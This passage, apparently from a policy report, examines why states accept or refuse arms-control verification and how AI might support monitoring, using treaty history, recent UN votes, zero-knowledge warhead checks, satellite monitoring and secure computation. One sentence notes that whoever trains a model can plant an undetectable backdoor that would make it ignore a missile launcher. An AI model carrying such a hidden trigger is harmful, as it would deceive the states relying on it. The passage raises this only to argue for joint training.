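The inspections ended as planned in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. If the accusation was right, Russia's violation came after the inspections had ended. This is consistent with inspections deterring cheating, but Russia's relations with NATO had also worsened, and Russia had new reasons to want such missiles.

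### An early-warning centre that never opened

In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Partly to prevent such mistakes, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share early-warning data. American and Russian officers worked side by side in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, in case the millennium computer bug caused false alarms. That June, Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow.

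The design dealt with most of the security objections in advance. Each side would supply processed information about launches, such as the time, the general type of missile and the direction of flight, but not its raw sensor data. Each would keep its own warning system. The Colorado trial had already shown that the officers could work together.

The centre never opened. The publicly known obstacles were disagreements over who would pay if something went wrong and whether Russia would tax the American equipment. These could be called sovereignty disputes, since they concern whose law applies, but they have little to do with fear of surveillance or attack. They may not have been decisive, because the centre still didn't open after the two governments settled a similar liability dispute in 2006, over a programme to dispose of plutonium. By then the governments were quarrelling over missile defence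 and NATO expansion, and neither seems to have thought the centre worth much political effort.

This case is discouraging for AI-based prevention because a project can fail from lack of interest even if its designers meet a state's main objections.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

Lethal autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules before the convention's November 2026 review conference, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Forty-two states, including France and Germany, said the draft was ready for formal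 negotiations. Britain did not join them, as the campaign group Article 36 complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations, the International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). But the convention works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

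Monitoring doesn't appear to have been at issue. The convention has no inspectors, so a new protocol would not normally have let anyone into a weapons factory, and press accounts of the conference describe arguments about legal status and procedure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the Associated Press attributed Russia's obstruction to a wish for more freedom to develop such weapons, and said the United States and other leading developers shared that wish. This is a journalist's judgement, not an official explanation, but the military-advantage explanation does predict that states would resist a limit even if nobody would inspect their compliance.

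The trade-off between transparency and security could still have shaped the talks indirectly, without anyone mentioning inspections. No major army would let inspectors examine the software inside its weapons. Diplomats know this, so perhaps nobody bothers to propose it. A state that meant to obey an agreement would then have to trust rivals it couldn't check, and might refuse to be bound for that reason.

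Another ban under the same convention is evidence against this being the main cause. In 1995 the convention's members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it, even though it has no inspectors either. Armies had little use for blinding lasers, whereas they are fighting wars with increasingly autonomous drones. How much a state wants the weapon seems to explain the difference better than how easily others could check compliance.

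Russia also seems to be using delaying tactics. In 2023, the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia objected that the text undermined the expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Three years later, Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings in Geneva, The News International reported.

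### Votes on AI in nuclear command

A UN resolution that would have opened nothing to inspection provides a stricter test. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members of the UN General Assembly demanded on 1 December 2025 that people keep control of nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that inform leaders and carry their orders. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect, and to tell other countries about them voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". According to the UN transcript, Mexico, which proposed the text, told delegates that the resolution created no new mechanism or process. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't legally binding.

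The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singaporean institute RSIS, reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

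Several governments that did not vote for the UN General Assembly to demand human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons accept the principle and will make the promise themselves. Biden and Xi did so in 2024, and Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in 2022, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes. India abstained in 2025, but in October 2026 one of its members of parliament told the First Committee that India espoused "the principle that the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)).

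Russia gave the fullest explanation among the nuclear powers that spoke before the vote. Its delegate said that the subject touched "extremely sensitive issues", that nuclear-armed states should be the main ones to discuss it, and that it belonged within wider talks on strategic stability. He also called the text premature because countries had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. He had a point about definitions, since the Arms Control Association also notes that countries have not agreed on definitions or limits for using AI in nuclear operations. But a government can publish a policy using its own definition, and the resolution left each government free to withhold anything sensitive.

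States without nuclear weapons raised different concerns. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Australia voted yes but had a similar reservation, and said it would support any constructive role for AI in reducing nuclear risk. Switzerland also voted yes but regretted that the text included too little about how AI might help prevent nuclear war. Egypt thought Mexico had weakened the text too much in search of agreement, only for the nuclear powers to "turn their back" anyway.

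In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly also mildly supports research into AI-based prevention, saying that AI's potential to improve the verification of nuclear disarmament "should be fully explored". Russia, Japan, Australia, Switzerland and Egypt did not object to this passage in the explanations they gave in the committee. But a vote for the whole resolution is weak evidence of what a state thinks about one paragraph.

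That autumn, states also voted on a separate proposal for a group of experts to study how to verify nuclear disarmament. France supported it but stressed that the group's conclusions could not bind anyone. The United States voted no, saying it shared the aim but objected to the cost. Russia also voted no. It considered the work pointless before countries had negotiated a treaty to verify, and said it would give no weight to the group's findings. All three countries have nuclear secrets to protect, and the group would not have inspected any of the three, so fear of exposing those secrets can't easily explain why France voted differently.

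The United States also changed its position on military AI more generally. In 2024 the First Committee approved a resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later the United States voted against a similar text, whose main new step was a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva. The American delegation said this risked leading towards "a global governance regime", and that trying to decide AI's future at the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty" (quoted in Bjertén and Varella). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI, and to technology companies' complaints that even mild international controls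 would hold them back.

American military secrets were much the same in both years, but the administration had changed. That suggests the cause was domestic politics, driven by military and commercial ambitions. The American explanation also shows that governments can raise sovereignty objections even when nobody is asking for access. The United States objected to what an informal meeting might one day become. Designers can limit what an inspection reveals to almost nothing, but they can't easily reassure a government that objects to the first step because of where it might lead.

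### What accompanied acceptance

Besides accepting an agreement in full or refusing it, governments can usually accept a narrower one, make a voluntary promise, or put off the decision.

| Case | Access required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Flights over the whole country | Refusal |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Flights with limited cameras and host officers | Acceptance, then withdrawal by the two largest members |
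| Test ban, 1963 | Visits to the sites of suspicious tremors | Narrower agreement without visits |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Visits to listed sites and monitoring at factory gates | Acceptance, after narrowing the access |
| Early-warning centre, 2000 | Processed launch data | Delay that became permanent |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | None | Refusal or abstention by all nuclear-armed states, some of which had made voluntary pledges |
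| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | None known | Delay until 2028 |

In the cases where rivals accepted a binding limit, they either could check compliance from outside or had restricted access to listed places and agreed tools. The limits also left both sides some substitute for what they gave up, as most arms treaties do. Political leaders on both sides wanted an agreement enough to overrule some of their own officials. The early-warning centre required little access but lacked sustained political interest.

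Voluntary promises are the easiest to obtain because the state writes them itself and decides what to reveal. During the 2025 nuclear debates, China told the First Committee that transparency measures should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions. Such promises can reassure others, but a rival can't check them and the next government can drop them.

These cases suggest that security objections often determine what kind of monitoring states will accept, while the decision to seek an agreement depends more on how much states want the weapon and on their relations with each other. The 1963 test ban is good evidence for the effect on monitoring, and the recent UN votes clearly show that removing inspections doesn't guarantee acceptance. Neither shows that fear of exposure is unimportant, because a state can have several reasons to refuse, each sufficient on its own. If a state would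 reject a system both to keep its secrets and to keep its lead, protecting its secrets better won't change its decision until the second reason weakens.

There are too few cases to measure how much each reason contributes. The cases also aren't independent, because Washington and Moscow dominate nearly all of them, and the historical ones are famous partly because they ended dramatically. Several possible causes usually changed together, as they did between the refusal of Open Skies in 1955 and its acceptance in 1992. Proposals that officials judged too intrusive to put forward are missing from the cases. The internal papers that Coe and Vaynman drew on help fill this gap, but comparable papers on the 2025 votes will probably stay secret for decades.

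## Can a system be designed so that states will accept it?

Better design may persuade a government that would accept a limit but fears what monitors will learn or what others will do with the information, but it won't persuade one that wants the banned weapon or rejects international rules on principle. Negotiators and scientists have worked for decades on easing those fears about monitoring, mostly without AI.

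### Letting the host cover things up

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The accused state can't refuse, but under an arrangement called managed access, it can hide things unrelated to chemical weapons.

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the treaty's rules. At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, the host learns which site they want to see. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The host can dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival. Until then, the inspectors watch the exits and may check departing vehicles, but not people on foot or in their own cars.

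Inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit laboratory analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering them all. Suppose a base has 40 similar bunkers, five of which hold nerve gas. Inspectors who enter ten at random have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five, while the other 30 bunkers stay closed.

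In return, a host state that withholds access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion another way, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It can't use national security as an excuse to hide a violation. Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material, and the treaty's confidentiality annex is as binding as the treaty itself, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

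Managed access deals well with the fear that inspectors will see unrelated military or commercial secrets, but less well with the fear of what they might infer from what they are allowed to see. It also works best when a simple test can settle the question. A chemist can report that a sample contains no nerve agent without revealing anything else about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements of this kind, which experts can check against an objective standard. For example, a neutron detector distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. No comparable instrument can show what harm an AI system might do, so managed access would be harder to apply to a treaty on military AI.

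The record of managed access is mixed. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted thousands of routine inspections of declared sites. Each begins with a briefing of up to three hours that covers access restrictions and confidentiality, according to India's National Authority for the convention. Governments also practised challenge inspections, which are more intrusive, before the treaty existed. Spain gave the Conference on Disarmament a report on one such trial in June 1992. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no government has ever requested a real challenge inspection. When Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the treaty's inspectors to analyse samples in England instead of demanding to visit a Russian laboratory. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing loses credibility and may face an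 inspection in return. Governments have accepted managed access on paper, but nobody knows how it would work at a secret military site during a real dispute.

### Sharing the data and leaving the judgement to governments

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty addresses a different fear, that an international body will pass judgement on a state. About nine in ten of its 337 planned facilities worldwide are working. Seismometers detect shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound sensors monitor the oceans and the air, and filters trap radioactive particles and gases. Each country runs the stations on its territory, which send their data to a centre in Vienna. The centre shares the data and its analysis with every member that wants them, so members can draw their own conclusions.

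The centre can report the place and time of a seismic event and that it looked unlike an earthquake. Under the treaty, only the member states decide whether it was a nuclear test. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Governments drew their own conclusions from the seismic data and from traces of radioactive xenon that a station in northern Canada picked up about two weeks later.

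This arrangement reduces the fear of outside interference because no official in Vienna can find a state guilty. It also eases worries about spying, since a seismometer in Scotland reveals very little about the British armed forces. Because all members receive the same data, a small country doesn't have to rely on American or Russian accounts of what happened.

A country that hosts monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can still switch them off. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site near Nyonoksa killed at least five people, and within days several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped transmitting. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary, which was a reasonable argument because the treaty isn't in force.

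AI already has a small role in this network. NET-VISA, a program that uses probability to work out which signals come from the same event, missed about 60 per cent fewer events in tests than the software the centre was then using. The centre later began running it alongside the older software. Human analysts review the results before the centre publishes its main bulletin, and any government that doubts the bulletin can analyse the raw signals itself. A warning system for disease outbreaks could work the same way if states were willing to share the underlying data, but hospital records are much harder to share than seismic signals.

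The network is weakest at detecting very small explosions. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) proposes using a machine learning model to estimate the yield of such tests from the gamma rays they leave behind. Governments could then agree on a maximum yield, which might be easier to verify than a complete ban. Satellite images of preparations at the site could help show how much time passed between the explosion and the measurement. However, the inspecting side would fully control only the model's training, so it would depend on the host's cooperation for much of the rest.

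### Checking a warhead without learning its design

A treaty that limits warheads, not just missiles, needs a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead. Otherwise a state could dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. But the measurements that would prove an object is a warhead would also reveal how to build one.

The older solution is an information barrier, a machine that takes the measurements and shows only a pass or a fail. States have found these machines hard to trust because inspectors worry that the host has rigged the electronics, while the host worries that inspectors will extract the data (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*).

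In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a nuclear warhead without recording its secret design. It is a form of zero-knowledge verification, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Neutrons pass through the warhead and strike a row of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand. This "preload" exactly makes up for the neutrons the warhead will block.

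Suppose the two sides agree that each detector should finish at 1,000. The numbers here are invented.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 700 | 400 | 550 |
| Neutrons counted through a genuine warhead | 300 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons counted through a fake | 500 | 600 | 450 |
| **Total the inspectors see** | **1,200** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

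A genuine warhead produces a count of about 1,000 at every detector. The inspectors learn nothing about its design, because they knew to expect 1,000 before they arrived. The fake lets too many neutrons through to the first detector, which counts 1,200. Counts vary randomly, typically by about √1,000 ≈ 32, but this excess of 200 is more than six times that.

The random variation must not reveal anything about the warhead either. If the host could set each preload to an exact number, the total in detector 2 would vary more than the total in detector 1, because more of it would come from the warhead. After enough inspections, these differences would reveal the warhead's design. Exposing the detectors to neutrons makes the preloads random too, so all three totals vary by the same amount.

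The host could try to cheat by preparing preloads that match a fake. The protocol prevents this as follows:

1. The inspectors obtain a reference warhead that they have reason to believe is genuine, for example by choosing a deployed missile and having the host remove a warhead from it.
2. The host, working alone, prepares one set of preloaded detectors for the reference warhead and one for each warhead it wants to verify.
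3. The inspectors choose the angle of the warheads and the energy of the neutrons.
4. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead.
5. Both sides monitor the exposure and count the results.

Suppose the host presents one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, with nine sets of detectors matched to the fakes. It is safe only if the one honest set happens to go with the reference warhead, which has a one-in-ten chance. If a mismatch still escapes notice 10 per cent of the time, the host's overall chance of getting away with it is:

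0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

Three independent rounds would reduce this to about 0.7 per cent. Cheating also puts the host's own secrets at risk, because the totals are no longer flat and so carry information. An honest host that got its preloads wrong would run the same risk.

Philippe and colleagues built a working version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to hack. Instead of warheads, they used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. They placed seven detectors behind the cubes and added up the bubbles from ten exposures of about four minutes each, expecting a total of about 1,200 per detector.

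The genuine pattern gave a flat result within the expected variation. The test clearly detected three of the four fakes, in which the researchers had reversed the pattern, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect, because a genuine object would produce a deviation as large about 1.3 per cent of the time. If the two sides had agreed to reject only results that a genuine object would produce less than 1 per cent of the time, this fake would have passed. A threshold above 1.3 per cent would have caught it but also rejected more genuine objects. More exposures would help to tell fakes from genuine objects, but the parties would still have to negotiate the threshold.

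The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but didn't test the method on weapons. The method also can't find a warhead that the host never presents, and its results are reliable only if the reference warhead is genuine. It addresses the fear of revealing a warhead's design very well but does nothing about the fear of revealing where the warheads are.

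*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses that second fear. Each state would keep a record of its warheads and give the other side a digital seal for every entry. The seal hides the entry but makes it impossible to change later without detection. The state could prove, for instance, that its sealed records add up to no more than an agreed limit, without opening them. The prototype supports a Russian cryptographic standard and combines different sealing methods, so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography. So far it has run only in simulation. A state could use the system to prove that its records comply with the treaty, but somebody would still have to check that the records match the weapons.

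### Watching arsenals from orbit

New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, according to CSIS's *A New Era*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Such a promise is more useful if the other side can check it, and the plan Morić and Korda wrote for the Federation of American Scientists would allow checks without inspectors.

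Under an approach called "cooperative technical means", states would help each other's satellites instead of merely not interfering with them. Each side would declare the number, type and location of its deployed weapons, report new and scrapped ones, and then expose some of its weapons on request.

| What the host would do | What satellites could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
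| Open chosen silo doors and submarine hatches during a satellite pass | Whether there is a missile inside | Whether it is real or a decoy |
| Paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers | Which ones are at which base | Where launchers on patrol are |
| Uncover the front of a chosen missile | The most warheads it could be carrying | Whether each object is a warhead or a decoy |
| Restrict traffic at warhead stores | Whether heavy vehicles have moved | Whether a few warheads have left |

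The method in the last row relies most on AI. Radar satellites can detect ground changes of a few millimetres. Morić and Korda suggest covering the access roads with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that any lorry leaves a trace. AI software would search the radar data for unusual activity and alert human analysts.

The satellites would also have to pass often enough to catch a missile being loaded into its silo. Loading a large Russian SS-18 takes about 12 hours, according to a Sandia estimate from 2000 that Morić and Korda cite. If a satellite passed only once a day, a state that knew its orbit could load the missile between passes. Simulations suggest that commercial satellites now pass often enough to catch this.

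The AI has had much less testing than the satellites. Morić and Korda report no error rate for their aircraft-recognition demonstration at Dyagilevo, and a test at one airfield can't show how well the software would work at others. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a radar classifier works beyond the data it was trained on. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation* (Han, Ha and colleagues, 2025) tests software that picks out buildings and other structures in images of well-known nuclear complexes. That is useful for monitoring declared sites, but it is weak evidence that software could find a secret one.

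Random errors matter less here than in a search for rare violations, because the satellites can count the same bombers every day. If the software misses a different 5 per cent each time, a month of counts will reveal the true number. Errors that repeat are more serious. For example, software that counts the shapes of aircraft might keep counting wrecks as bombers. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, a radar image of one base, Belaya, didn't clearly show the condition of the aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Latest On Russian Aircraft Loss Assessments From Ukrainian Drone Strikes*.

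Those attacks also show why Russia might object. Dyagilevo was reportedly one of the targets. Russian air bases have dispersed their aircraft since the start of the war, and Russia is now building large shelters for its bombers, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers*. The shelters would protect the bombers from drones but also hide them from satellites. Russia could agree to briefly roll out chosen bombers, but it would worry about who else knew when they would be outside. To address similar worries about missiles, Morić and Korda propose keeping the time and place secret and the exposure very short.

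Some Americans would object for the opposite reason, that satellites reveal too little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argued that the United States couldn't verify Russian numbers without on-site inspections. It also complained that New START had dropped an earlier treaty's rules for counting warheads with remote data. Morić and Korda's plan could include such a rule. If every missile of one type counted as three warheads, 100 missiles would count as 300 warheads, whatever they carried. Both sides could check this figure, but a state could secretly load more than three on each missile.

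The plan's strongest selling point is that commercial images aren't secret, so a government that found a violation could publish the picture without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. Outsiders can already find a great deal. In 2021, independent researchers discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). The plan also avoids putting foreign inspectors on Russian soil, and both countries have lived with its limits before. But it does little to address the fear of being a target, which has become harder to dismiss since the war in Ukraine.

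### AI that sees less

Many objections to AI monitoring are to pooling data. Several designs avoid pooling by computing answers without requiring anyone to hand over the underlying data.

A simple version needs only addition and subtraction. Suppose three countries want to know their total number of unexplained pneumonia cases, but none wants to reveal its own figure. Country A has 40 cases, B has 10 and C has 25. A picks a secret random number, say 613, adds its 40 and sends 653 to B. B adds 10 and sends 663 to C. C adds 25 and sends 688 back to A, which subtracts 613 and announces the total, 75. B can't tell how much of 653 is A's random number, and C can't tell how much of 663 is.

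The example also shows how such schemes can fail. If A and C share their numbers, they can work out that B added 10. B could also lie about its cases, and the calculation would not reveal it. More advanced methods can resist some kinds of collusion, and can run an AI model on encrypted data without showing the data to the model's operator, but encryption cannot ensure that the data is true.

Another method, federated learning, trains a shared model while the data stays where it is. Each hospital or country trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions around the world trained a model this way to predict how much oxygen patients would need. This is encouraging for outbreak warning, although rival states may be less willing to cooperate than hospitals were in a pandemic. Researchers have shown that an attacker can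 sometimes reconstruct training data from the changes, so countries would also need to add encryption or random noise.

Designers can also limit what anyone may ask. A treaty system might answer only "Does this base have more launchers than declared?" without releasing the images. But an inspector who could freely ask "More than 500?", "More than 250?" and so on could identify any number up to 1,023 with ten questions. An agreement would have to limit the number of questions, much as New START limited each side to 18 inspections a year.

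All of these designs still require states to trust the model, so one option is to build it together. From 2007, British and Norwegian scientists jointly developed an information barrier for checking warheads, although Norway has no nuclear weapons and Britain could not legally share its secrets. Rivals could do something similar with AI by agreeing on public training data, training the model twice on separate computers and checking that the two copies match. Inspecting a finished model isn't enough, because cryptographers proved in 2022 that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test would find. With such a backdoor, a tiny change to an image could make the software ignore a missile launcher.

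Once the states have agreed on a model, each needs to know that the other is running it. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this without revealing the input, but they are slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which a proof for a single output of Llama-13B, a fairly small language model from 2023, took 803 seconds on one powerful chip. At that rate, proofs for 10,000 outputs would take about 93 days. More chips and better methods would shorten this, and a treaty might need proofs for only a random sample. A proof would show only that the agreed model produced the answer, which could still be wrong.

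That is why most designs keep people in the process, and why a state should be able to contest an alarm. The chemical weapons rules are a useful model because they let a host state choose how to answer a suspicion but require it to try. Suppose software detects unusual traffic at a warhead store. The treaty's staff could check the images and send them privately to the host, which could then explain the traffic or open the store's doors while a satellite passes overhead. The other members would hear about the alarm only if the host refused. Morić and Korda argue that refusing to clarify is a better sign of cheating than anything inspectors usually find.

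A state can answer an accusation only if it knows what the accusation is based on. *Satellite Imagery Analysis for Critical Infrastructure* (Elliott, Shields and colleagues, 2022) describes work on software that detects nuclear facilities in satellite images and helps explain its results. Such an explanation might show the accused state that the software had mistaken a cooling tower for something else, but it would also show a cheating state what to disguise. Time limits are also difficult to set. Five days to respond would be reasonable for a vaccine factory, but too long if a missile crew needs only 12 hours to act.

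### What engineering cannot settle

Each side has to trust hardware that the other side might have altered. In the warhead protocol, the host makes more detectors than the inspection needs, and the inspectors choose which to use and take some of the others home to test. If the host had tampered with five of 20 detectors and the inspectors took ten home at random, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. This works because the detectors are simple tubes of gel. A modern chip has billions of transistors, and a laboratory might test one thoroughly without finding a hidden function. The physicists avoided this problem by not using electronics, which an AI system can't do.

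Countries also differ greatly in their ability to check each other's work. A zero-knowledge proof reassures a government only if it has cryptographers who understand the proof, or trusts someone else's. Equal access to data is less useful to a country with two analysts than to one with 500. Any customer can in principle use commercial satellites, but many of the best belong to American companies. In March 2025, Washington suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. A country that relied on such images to verify a treaty could lose them in the same way. Training and shared laboratories would narrow the gap, but the leading powers may prefer to keep their advantage.

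Finally, members have to decide who may act on a finding, and existing treaties differ widely on this. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of 51 council members. To keep inspectors out, a state accused of making nerve gas would need 31 votes against the inspection, while one accused of a nuclear test would need only 22 members to vote no or abstain. No accused state has yet faced either vote. An AI alarm could work under either rule, but a government might accept the software under one and reject it under the other.
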